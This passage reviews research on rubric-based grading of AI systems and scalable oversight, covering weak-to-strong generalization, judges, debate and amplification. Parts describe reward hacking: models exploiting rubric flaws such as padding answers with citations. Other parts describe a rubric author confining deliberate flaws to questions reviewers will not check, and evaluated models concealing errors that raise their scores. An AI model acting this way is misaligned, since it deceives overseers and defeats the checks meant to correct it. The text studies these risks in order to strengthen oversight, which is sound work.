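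*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models could work out such standards themselves. The task was to grade the sources AI systems cite when answering questions about the news. Experts in fields such as journalism and foreign policy helped write the standards, which sort sources into six types and flag state-controlled outlets. The researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to build a judge that applied these standards. For comparison, Claude Code and another coding agent, Codex, each wrote a rubric from a short task description and example answers, then revised it once.

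| Measure of agreement with experts | Expert standards | Claude Code's own rubric | Codex's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (agreement beyond chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In each row, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The gap was widest for bad sources. The experts' definition of these included commercial content, informal sources and outlets writing outside their area of competence. It did not treat a broadcaster as state-controlled merely because it received public money. A model could understand all these distinctions and still not guess that this panel wanted them.

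The comparison favours the expert-guided judge. Success was measured by agreement with expert consensus, so the experts were right by definition. The researchers had also tuned their judge on labelled examples that the two agents never saw. They call the comparison preliminary, and several of them work for Forum AI, which builds evaluation systems of this kind. The result shows that capable models did not recover the experts' standard from a brief description. It leaves open whether that standard serves readers better and whether a few labelled examples would have narrowed the gap.

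Chandra and colleagues, who are physicists, describe a similar division of labour. They say that current agents lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting, and that when asked to propose new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. They are speaking from experience and did not measure this. If they are right, a physicist who calculates less reliably than Astra can still choose which calculations are worth doing.

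Medical rubrics mix what a patient needs with the rubric author's solution to the case, which makes low scores hard to interpret. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) used five difficult cases written by clinicians, who built the rubrics from their own ideal answers. Three frontier models all failed 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians considered critical. The paper attributes this to failures of clinical reasoning, and some examples support that explanation. In one, the models ruled out a blood-pressure drug for a pregnant patient with asthma when they should have weighed its risks against its benefits.

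The researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%. This selects for difficult medicine, but also for rubrics that require points another good clinician might leave out. One case accounted for 33 of the 55 criteria that every model failed. A second clinician reviewed each rubric, but that is a weaker check than having the clinician answer the case without seeing the rubric. If other specialists answered the same cases and also missed most of these criteria, the problem would more likely be the rubrics than the models.

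HealthBench raises the same question on a larger scale. According to Ismail and colleagues, 262 physicians helped build its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and the best model in the original evaluation scored 60%. This score measures how far the model's answers met the physicians' criteria, not whether a physician would have answered better. To test this, physicians could revise a model's answers, and other physicians could compare the versions without knowing which is which. If the reviewers prefer the revisions, physicians still have medical knowledge to contribute to the rubric. If they do not, the criteria that prescribe treatment need checking against evidence, while those that describe what patients want may still be sound.

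## Whether a strong model can surpass the weak author who scores it

A stronger model trained on a weaker author's scores could learn the author's mistakes. Research on weak-to-strong generalization suggests that a model can avoid many of them, but the models in that research learned from labels, and training on rubric scores works differently.

### Why weak labels might be enough

A large language model has probably learned more about many tasks from its training text than a weak supervisor could teach it. In an example from Burns and colleagues, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to indicate which ability the model should use.

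Labels can show a strong model which distinction to use even if many of them are wrong. Suppose a novice sorts 1,000 programs into secure and insecure ones and gets 700 right. A strong model that can already tell secure from insecure code will fit these labels much better by using that distinction than by using an irrelevant one, such as program length.

To copy the other 300 labels, the model would have to predict when the novice makes mistakes. If the mistakes have no pattern, or none that the model can represent, it does best by labelling every program correctly, which makes it more accurate than the novice who trained it.

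### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested this argument in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of a larger model on those labels and another on correct labels. The second copy's performance was the ceiling. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that the first copy closed.

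| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | raised about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | clear improvement, mostly for wide gaps |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | added 10–20 points |

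For the language questions, the remedy was an extra training term that rewards the strong model for keeping its own confident predictions when a label contradicts them. For chess, it was a chain of intermediate models, each training the next larger one. For chatbot answers, the researchers first trained the strong model on the conversations without the ratings.

Comparing chatbot answers is the closest of these tasks to grading, and it had the weakest results. If a supervisor picks the better answer 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a PGR of 10% means the strong model is right only 61% of the time. Burns and colleagues suggest that language models may not represent this task as clearly as the others before fine-tuning, in which case the first step of the argument fails.

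The strong models also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with it more often than it was right, and they began to overfit to its errors in less than one pass through the data. Larger models copied less, but that may not last, because future models trained on human writing should be very good at predicting what people will say. To simulate this, the researchers added the weak model's verdict to every question, so that the strong model could repeat it. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra training term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

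Some of the success could have come from similar questions in the models' training text. To rule this out, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still recovered 40–60% of the gap.

### Which mistakes the strong model copies

Later theory makes the last step of the argument more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide the supervisor's error into a part that the strong model can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. In the simplest case, the strong model inherits only the first part:

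$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{strong model's error} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

$A$ is the error that the strong model would make even with correct labels. The strong model beats its supervisor when $\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce strong models with errors of 3 or 6. With $A = 2$, for instance, an inherited error of 1 gives 3 and an inherited error of 4 gives 6. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how accurate the strong model will be.

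Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a model trained on a supervisor's labels is better or worse than the supervisor. They construct two situations with identical observable data, including the supervisor's labels and the trained model's predictions. In one, the trained model's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Some correct labels are enough to tell the two apart. The proofs cover only linear learners, but a rubric author whose model now scores higher on the rubric faces the same difficulty, and would need at least some verdicts from a better source.

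Other theoretical work supports parts of this account. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a strong model never copies errors outside its main representations, however much it overfits. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its labels too closely. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which analyses models that learn to grade, assumes that the strong model already knows the relevant concepts. Such proofs show what follows if the first step holds, but not how often it holds.

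Goel and colleagues note that the "weak" teacher in these experiments is a specialist, because it has been fine-tuned on the task. They explain that a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% because the two models know different things, so the student adds the teacher's knowledge to its own. The case of a weak rubric author is less favourable because the evaluated model starts out better than the author. Finishing ahead of the author therefore proves little, and the model has to improve on its own performance before training.

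The best method from Wen and colleagues' AI agents, which had reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, also worked on other tasks with newer models. It reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse, because it relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were poorer for code. Wen and colleagues give a similar reason for the failure at production scale, where the model's untrained preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect better questioning would have drawn out more of the model's knowledge.

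### Fitting labels and maximizing scores

All of these experiments trained a model to predict labels. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to raise the scores of its own answers. Reinforcement learning changes how much damage an error can do, and the damage depends on whether the error is random or systematic.

Suppose a weak author's rubric grades one answer to each of 1,000 medical questions. Half the answers are right, and the rubric misgrades 100 of the 1,000. If the errors are random, it fails 50 right answers and passes 50 wrong ones. If they are systematic, it passes all the right answers and also 100 wrong ones that cite a study, because the author took citations as a sign of reliability.

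| Rubric's errors | Model trained to predict the verdicts | Model trained to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random | can learn to judge nearly all the answers correctly | still does best by being right |
| Systematic | judges 900 correctly if it learns the flaw, more if it does not | can pass every time by citing studies |

Random errors do limited harm in both kinds of training. A right answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%, so right answers still earn more reward on average, although the noise slows learning.

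The systematic error is much worse when the model is trained to pass the rubric. On the 500 questions it cannot answer, the model can pass only by citing a study, so training makes citations more common. Eventually all 500 wrong answers cite a study and pass. The rubric's error rate rises from 10% to 50% with no change in its wording. Training also doesn't favor solving the other 500 questions, since citing a study would pass there too.

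A model trained to predict verdicts cannot change how often the flaw matters, because somebody else chose the answers and the flaw affects only 100 of them. A model that maximizes its score writes its own, so it can produce more answers that the flaw affects. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single, brittle estimate of what the rubric should be.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on the model being evaluated. The mistakes in an answer key may look random to most readers, but a model that can predict what the author would write can score full marks by making the same mistakes.

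A stronger model might find such flaws sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against the same judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, and used another learned judge to measure the real quality of the answers. The largest model reached the highest quality but peaked at about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320 and the two smallest near the end of training. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger models did better. Exploiting the judge's weaknesses is one possible reason the larger models declined earlier, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

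### Learning from a fixed set of graded answers

A developer could try to keep the advantage of fitting labels by using the weak author's rubric to grade a fixed set of existing answers, then training the strong model to predict the verdicts. The strong model would not receive a score for its own answers.

The weak-to-strong results suggest that the strong model should become a better grader than the rubric where the rubric's errors have no pattern, but should copy errors with an obvious pattern, such as a preference for long answers. Burns and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in different ways while keeping the error rate the same. The model quickly learned the errors when they flipped the labels of the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when they flipped labels at random. Their results on chatbot preferences suggest that the improvement over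 the rubric would be small for grading open-ended answers.

This procedure produces a better grader, but a better grader does not by itself produce better answers. If the developer then uses the grader's scores as a reward, the model is again trained to maximize a score and can exploit any flaws that remain in the grader. Burns and colleagues list as one of their assumptions that either the grader can withstand this optimization or a small amount of it is enough.

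The model can also be trained to imitate the answers that scored best. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained one of its comparison models this way on about 26,000 answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Even this mild selection magnifies a systematic error. In the medical example, one in five wrong answers cites a study. If the model writes six answers to a question it cannot solve, the chance that at least one cites a study is $1 - 0.8^6$, or 74%, so the flaw would appear in 74% of the selected answers to those questions, up from 20%. Learning from all the verdicts, including the failures, avoids this.

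Giving up reinforcement learning may also greatly reduce performance. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4% on HealthBench, while reinforcement learning with the best rubrics reached 35.9%. The fine-tuned model imitated experts rather than learning from a weak author's verdicts, but the gap in scores shows why developers prefer to maximize scores.

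In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes the strong model's current answers instead of scoring them, and the strong model learns from the critiques. This improved the strong model over successive rounds on reasoning and alignment tests. Unlike a bare score, a written critique lets the strong model use its own knowledge to decide which objections are sound.

### The nearest tests with weaker rubric authors

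No published experiment appears to cleanly test whether a weaker model's rubrics can improve a stronger one, by either fitting or maximizing. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *ARCO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches, such as when a particular professor's university was founded. A second model wrote three criteria for each step and scored the step against them, so it was both author and judge. They varied the second model's size and measured how often the trained model's final answer was exactly right.

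| Size of rubric model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 42.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.4% |
| 4 billion | 42.8% |
| 8 billion | 42.0% |

The smallest rubric model did as well as a rubric model the same size as the model being trained. The trained model had started at 34.4%. But the smallest rubric model had a lot of help. It first learned from rubrics and scores by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and during training the researchers kept adjusting it so that its scores for the steps added up to the true outcome, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best method that rewarded only the true outcome, with no rubric, reached 41.0%. The differences between the rubric models are too small to rank them on a test of 500 questions.

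*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that a model trained with rubrics from an 8-billion-parameter author outperformed Qwen3-32B on four tests of chat and writing. It also outperformed a model trained with rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter author. The small author had an advantage in this comparison because its rubrics could adapt to the answers during training, while the large author wrote only from the question. This suggests that seeing the answers can compensate for smaller size, but the experiment did not vary the author's ability alone.

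*GenRubric* provides evidence about evaluation without training. Chen and colleagues had small models write rubrics for ranking answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rubrics from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write them picked the same top answer as the expert rubric on 38% of questions, compared with 22% for rubrics from GPT-5.2. A weaker model can therefore write useful criteria for comparing stronger models' answers. But those answers already existed, so no model had adapted to exploit the criteria.

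A direct test would use rubric authors who are clearly less capable than the evaluated model and have no access to rubrics from stronger models or to true outcomes. One copy of the model would train to maximize the rubric score, and another would train on a fixed set of answers scored with the rubric. Experts who took no part in the training would then check whether each copy had improved.

### When the model outgrows its judge

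A judge can also fall behind the model it grades. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the stronger ones solved 42–50%. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one without a rubric or an answer key.

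The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three different ways. All nine versions did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the older answers changed little, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

The decline may have other causes besides better answers. The test included a question only if the same model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly, and for a strong model those questions are likely to be harder. Nearly all the judges also did worse, by up to 10 points, on new questions than on ones they had seen in training.

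An answer key would probably reduce the problem, but not for criteria such as "the proof is sound", where a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Retraining the judge works only while someone can supply correct verdicts on the new answers. Singh and colleagues had such verdicts because the mathematics problems came with known solutions.

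## When using the rubric amounts to trusting its author

A weak judge can often apply a strong author's criteria without being able to tell whether they are good. Its verdicts may still be accurate, but only because the author wrote a good rubric.

The argument that this amounts to trusting the author has two premises. One is that the judge can tell whether an answer meets each criterion. The other is that nobody except the author can tell whether a criterion is right or whether one is missing. Suppose the right rubric is $R$ but the author supplies $R'$. A careful judge will pass the answers that satisfy $R'$, so its verdict on an answer $x$ is wrong exactly when the two rubrics disagree:

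$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) = P\big(R'(x) \neq R(x)\big)$$

The formula includes neither the judge's skill at the task nor the author's reason for supplying $R'$, so an honest mistake and a hidden aim affect the verdicts in the same way.

The second premise can fail even when the author is far more capable than the judge. A judge that could not factorise 8,633 can still recognise that "the two numbers multiply to 8,633" is the right criterion for that task. Using a rubric amounts to trusting its author only when the judge cannot check the criteria, regardless of whether the judge could have written them.

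### Substituting a worse rubric

A simple test of the second premise is to replace the rubric with a slightly worse one and see whether anyone in the scheme objects. The test also needs sound rubrics for comparison, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to every rubric would pass. If reviewers object to a share $d$ of the worsened rubrics and a share $f$ of the sound ones, then $d - f$ measures how well they tell the two apart. Using the rubric amounts entirely to trusting its author when this difference is near 0, partly when it is in between, and not at all when it is near 1.

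The grading experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* comes close to this test. Without a rubric, all three Claude judges passed every correct report on security weaknesses in computer systems. With a rubric written by Claude Opus, they failed nearly all of the correct reports, mostly for leaving out things the task had never required. The judges could answer only yes or no to each check, so they could not object.

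Aich and colleagues asked a judge directly whether rubrics were defective. They made eight copies of each of 60 expert rubrics and damaged half the criteria in each copy, using a different kind of defect for each of the eight. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged copies and the 60 originals. It named the right defect or correctly reported none in 57% of cases, but it recognised only 18% of the originals as sound. $f$ was therefore 0.82, so $d - f$ could not have exceeded 0.18 even if the model had flagged every damaged rubric. It labelled about 180 rubrics as grading the wrong objective, when only 60 had that defect.

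### Competence and intentions

Trusting a rubric's author means expecting it to be competent enough to make few mistakes and to intend the rubric to reward good answers. A more capable author deserves more trust in its competence, but it can also do more harm if trust in its intentions is misplaced.

Spot checks can miss deliberate flaws more easily than careless errors. Suppose a reviewer who knows the right verdicts tests a rubric on 100 random questions. If a careless author's rubric is wrong on 5% of questions, the reviewer will find at least one error with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. An author who wants a particular kind of bad answer to pass can confine the flaw to 0.1% of questions, which reduces the chance of finding it to about 10%. If the author knows which questions the reviewer will use, it can make sure the flaw doesn't affect them.

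A deliberate flaw in a rubric may not look like a flaw. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that natural-looking changes to a rubric's wording can shift a judge's preferences, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts keep the bias after the rubric is replaced.

A rubric's author can also impose its own standard without meaning to. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, models reviewed rubrics for gaps and ambiguity. When one model reviewed a hand-written rubric, it added requirements it considered good practice, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. This happened because the judges enforced the model's different standard for a good report, not because the model lacked ability or tried to deceive.

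### False criteria and missing ones

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. Ibuprofen would raise the risk of bleeding. A good rubric gives 1 point for stating a dose, 1 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for warning against ibuprofen. A safe answer suggests paracetamol and meets all three criteria. A dangerous answer recommends ibuprofen but still states a dose and says when to see a doctor.

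| Rubric | Safe answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False criterion: "recommends ibuprofen" replaces the warning | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Missing criterion: the warning is left out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The false criterion does more damage because it ranks the dangerous answer first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading, similarly reports that negated rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete ones lowered them gradually.

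But a false criterion is also easier to find than a missing one. A judge with a little medical knowledge may question "recommends ibuprofen", and one with none can look it up. When the warning is missing, every remaining criterion is correct. The judge might recognize the interaction if asked about it, but the rubric doesn't mention it. To notice the gap, the judge has to do the author's job of working out what a good answer needs.

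*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with lists of acceptable answers. Models reviewing the lists noticed planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. In one comparison that subtracted false alarms, they noticed 30% of wrong entries and 9% of omissions, and the figure for omissions was not clearly above zero. Most of the models were older and worked without extended reasoning. When a simple rule defined the list, reasoning almost eliminated GPT-5.1's difficulty in writing a complete one, but medical rubrics rarely follow from a simple rule.

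Small gaps may be the hardest to notice. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of the time were worse at detecting deleted text when less of it was missing, and much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Rubrics don't have placeholders for missing criteria. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria, a simulated expert panel still rated the remaining ones as highly as before. The panel's ratings fell sharply when the researchers instead changed criteria to measure the wrong objective.

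A stronger judge that sticks to the rubric does not make up for missing criteria either. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge roughly halved the loss in overall quality compared with the weaker one, but it could not apply criteria that nobody had written.

### Having a person read the rubric

Rubrics are short and reusable, so a person could read a rubric once and then rely on it for thousands of answers. Reading works well for catching criteria that go beyond the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics frequently include such criteria, and a reader with the task at hand can remove them.

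Independent experts reviewed the rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. They marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed 93.9% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer would dispute about one criterion in a rubric of 20. The reviewers were not asked what was missing from the rubrics.

Criteria that each look reasonable to a reader can also reject many good answers when combined. If an answer must pass ten checks, and each check independently fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers ($0.95^{10}$) pass all ten.

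The saving also disappears when each question has its own rubric. At ten seconds per criterion, reading all the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set would take about 400 to 1,100 hours.

A reader as capable as the rubric's author can properly check the rubric by reading it. A weaker reader can catch irrelevant criteria and obvious errors, but still has to trust the author about what a good answer needs.

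### Trying it on answers of known quality

Testing a rubric on real answers reveals defects that reading it does not. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The criterion "no other sheet is modified" seems clear until an attempt changes only the formatting of another sheet. Judges could then reasonably disagree about whether the attempt meets the criterion.

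Chen and colleagues tried the approach on test sets that models wrote to check programs, which work like rubrics for code. These test sets rejected 58–92% of correct programs. When the researchers discarded every test set that failed a known correct program, wrongful rejections fell to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the test sets remained. Most of the errors were in the tests' expected results. Replacing these with the output of a correct program produced 3 to 11 times as many usable test sets, which still caught 94% of wrong programs.

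Testing a rubric only on known correct answers is not enough, because a rubric that requires nothing will pass them all. Before the repair, 43% of the weakest author's surviving test sets required nothing. Testing mainly on flawed answers, however, can make a rubric that fails almost everything look accurate. One model-written rubric in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* failed 99% of flawed reports and 94% of correct ones. On a collection where 90% of the reports were flawed, its accuracy would still be 89%.

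Testing a rubric can expose a missing criterion only if at least one test answer has the fault that criterion would catch. In the same experiments, a rubric had gained a check from human pass and fail labels for whether a report covered every real weakness, including those the rubric's author had not foreseen. When a model reviewed the rubric without the labels, it deleted this check as vague. Detection of reports that omitted an unforeseen weakness then fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. The researchers largely prevented such losses by testing each revision on labelled reports and protecting checks derived from labels. With these safeguards, nine of the ten series of revisions that had otherwise deteriorated stayed within five points of their original quality.

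*SoK* recommends having experts review any rubric a model drafts and testing it on answers with known outcomes. Together, these steps make the rubric author's competence much easier to verify. But the test relies on labellers to supply the correct verdicts, so some of the trust shifts from the author to them. When the evaluated model is more capable than every available labeller, its best answers may have no reliable labels, even though those are the most important ones to grade correctly.

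### Training the judge to reject bad rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tried to give the judge itself some protection against bad rubrics. They first measured how much a bad rubric hurts its judgments. Two 8-billion-parameter judges had to choose the better of two answers, where the worse one was often more polished. The test used 300 questions for which the underlying model had written at least one good and one poor rubric.

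| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Poor rubrics made both judges less accurate than they had been with no rubric, so the judges followed guidance that contradicted their own more accurate judgments. The size of the effect is partly a result of how the rubrics were chosen, because GPT-5 had sorted them into good and poor partly by how well each one separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

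To train a more critical judge, the researchers generated 16 rubrics for each of about 5,000 pairs of answers with a known preference. For each pair they kept the rubric that moved the model furthest towards the right choice and the one that moved it furthest towards the wrong choice. The judge learned to label a rubric helpful or misleading before deciding. If it labelled the rubric misleading, it judged the answers again without the rubric.

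| Judge | 10% of rubrics poor | 90% of rubrics poor |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary training | 53% | 39% |
| Tulu3-8B, trained to reject | 51% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reject | 76% | 70% |

When most rubrics were poor, the training raised Tulu3's score by 7 points and Qwen3's by 18. Rejecting poor rubrics probably does not explain all of Qwen3's gain. If the ordinary Qwen3 judge had ignored every poor rubric and followed every good one, it would have scored about $0.9 \times 61.0 + 0.1 \times 74.7$, or 62%, which is less than the trained judge scored. The extra training may also have made it a better judge in general. The trained Tulu3 judge scored below the 51% that the same calculation gives for Tulu3. When most rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than without the training, which suggests that it rejected some useful ones.

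The judge learned to distrust rubrics by training on pairs whose right answer was already known, so this method also relies on labels. The misleading rubrics were a small model's ordinary mistakes, not a stronger author's attempts to deceive. The judge has little basis for rejecting a rubric on a subject it knows nothing about, and it may override a correct rubric when it firmly believes something false.

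A weak judge can also do better by trusting a rubric than by questioning it, if the rubric's author is competent and honest. Across four tests, the Tulu3 judge that could reject rubrics averaged 58.3%, while an ordinary Tulu3 judge that followed rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B averaged 70.4%.

### Comparing several authors

If several authors write rubrics separately, a reviewer can compare the rubrics to find possible problems, especially omissions. If only one of three authors includes the warning about ibuprofen, the reviewer can examine that criterion and see that the other two rubrics lack it. If each author forgets the warning 30% of the time, all three will forget it only 2.7% of the time if their omissions are independent, but 30% of the time if they always forget it together.

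Models often share errors, so the real figure will usually lie in between. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku all pushed rubrics in the same direction when revising them. All three come from one company, and rubric authors from different developers might have differed more. Agreement between rubric authors is also weak evidence about their intentions if they have the same owner or similar training.

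When the authors disagree, somebody also has to decide which criteria to keep, and the scheme then depends on whoever decides. Keeping every criterion would produce a rubric that fails good answers, since model-written rubrics often contain unnecessary requirements.

### An author without an opponent

Debate, a method proposed in 2018, deals with a similar imbalance by having strong models argue before a weaker judge. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer unopposed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that earlier studies found debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything, and found smaller gains.

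Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. One of the judges that benefited could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own.

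Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had given its opinion. It accepted that opinion on trust, much as a judge may accept a rubric. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

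Other recent results are mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better when the strong models worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title and notes earlier work in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge.

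Like the consultant, a rubric author normally states what matters without anyone arguing that criterion 4 is false or that a warning is missing. A critic could raise such objections, turning an omission into a specific claim, such as "ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin", that even a weak judge might be able to look up. In the debate experiments, debaters argued over answers to problems with verifiable solutions, so the results do not show how well this would work for rubrics. The critic would also have to be good enough to find the author's mistakes, and independent enough to report them.

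### Where the reduction holds

The substitution test gives different results for the thirteen orderings of author (A), judge (J) and evaluated model (M). The table assumes that the judge is allowed to object to the rubric. A judge that has to apply every criterion as written provides no check on the author in any of the orderings.

| Ordering | Who could notice a worse rubric? | Reduction to trust |
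|---|---|---|
| J > A > M; J > A = M; J > M > A; J = M > A; M > J > A | The judge | Largely absent |
| J = A > M; J = A = M; M > J = A | The judge, except where it shares the author's blind spots | Partial |
| A > J > M | The judge, on questions it can answer itself | Partial |
| A = M > J; M > A > J | The evaluated model, but its own score is at stake | Complete unless someone can check its objections |
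| A > J = M; A > M > J | Nobody, where the judge depends on the author's knowledge | Complete |

The evaluated model can raise useful objections to a rubric when it is at least as capable as the rubric's author. GPT-6 Astra's disagreements with the answer keys in TheoPhysEval led physicists to find errors in their solutions. But a model in training also gains from making false objections and from not reporting errors that raise its score.

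Within a single exam, a judge may be able to check the answer key on some questions and have to trust it on others. In Lin's experiment, the judges could have challenged a wrong key on the mathematics and civics questions that they could work out themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, they would probably have had to accept the key even if it was wrong.

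## Building a stronger author from weaker ones

An author that developers already trust may be too weak to write good rubrics for the next model. Amplification makes such an author more capable by giving it more time, tools or copies of itself. If the amplified author can oversee a stronger model, that model can become the next author.

### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a version of this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person faces a question that is too hard to answer alone. The person asks a series of easier subquestions, a copy of the model answers each one, and the person combines the results. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation, and the next round uses copies of the improved model. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical blog post, writes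 the process for a person $H$ and a model $A_n$ as

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

The method works only if a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

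The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program split the questions, so the experiment does not show whether people can split realistic tasks.

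### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to evaluation. A user trains a first model with unaided feedback. That model then helps the user evaluate a second, more capable model, which helps evaluate a third. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, the user could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are all easier tasks than writing a novel.

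This only works if the evaluation covers everything that matters, because training can arbitrarily change any neglected aspect of the novel. The researchers suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one model to the next or the process can correct them.

### One round with a rubric

In the earlier example, a patient who takes warfarin asks what to take for a headache. A trusted model has to write the rubric for training a stronger model. One copy of the trusted model looks up how common painkillers interact with warfarin, a second lists ways in which plausible advice could harm the patient, and a third tests the draft rubric on sample answers. The trusted model combines their findings, and a judge that is cheap to run uses the rubric to score the stronger model's answers during training.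 If the stronger model passes its safety tests, it writes the next rubric with the same help.

High scores on medical answers are not enough to qualify the new model as a rubric author, because they don't show that it can write good rubrics or that it has good intentions.

Mei and colleagues' *Deep Research as Rubric* gave the rubric author search tools, one ingredient of amplification. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested the loop itself in *EvoLM*. Their 8-billion-parameter model alternated between 50 steps of training on its own rubrics and 50 steps of learning to write better ones, while a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored the answers. A rubric earned a reward if it led the judge to score the better of two answers higher.

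| Rubric author | Trained model's average on twelve tests |
|---|---|
| The model itself, trained to write rubrics | 69.3% |
| The same model without rubric training | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% |

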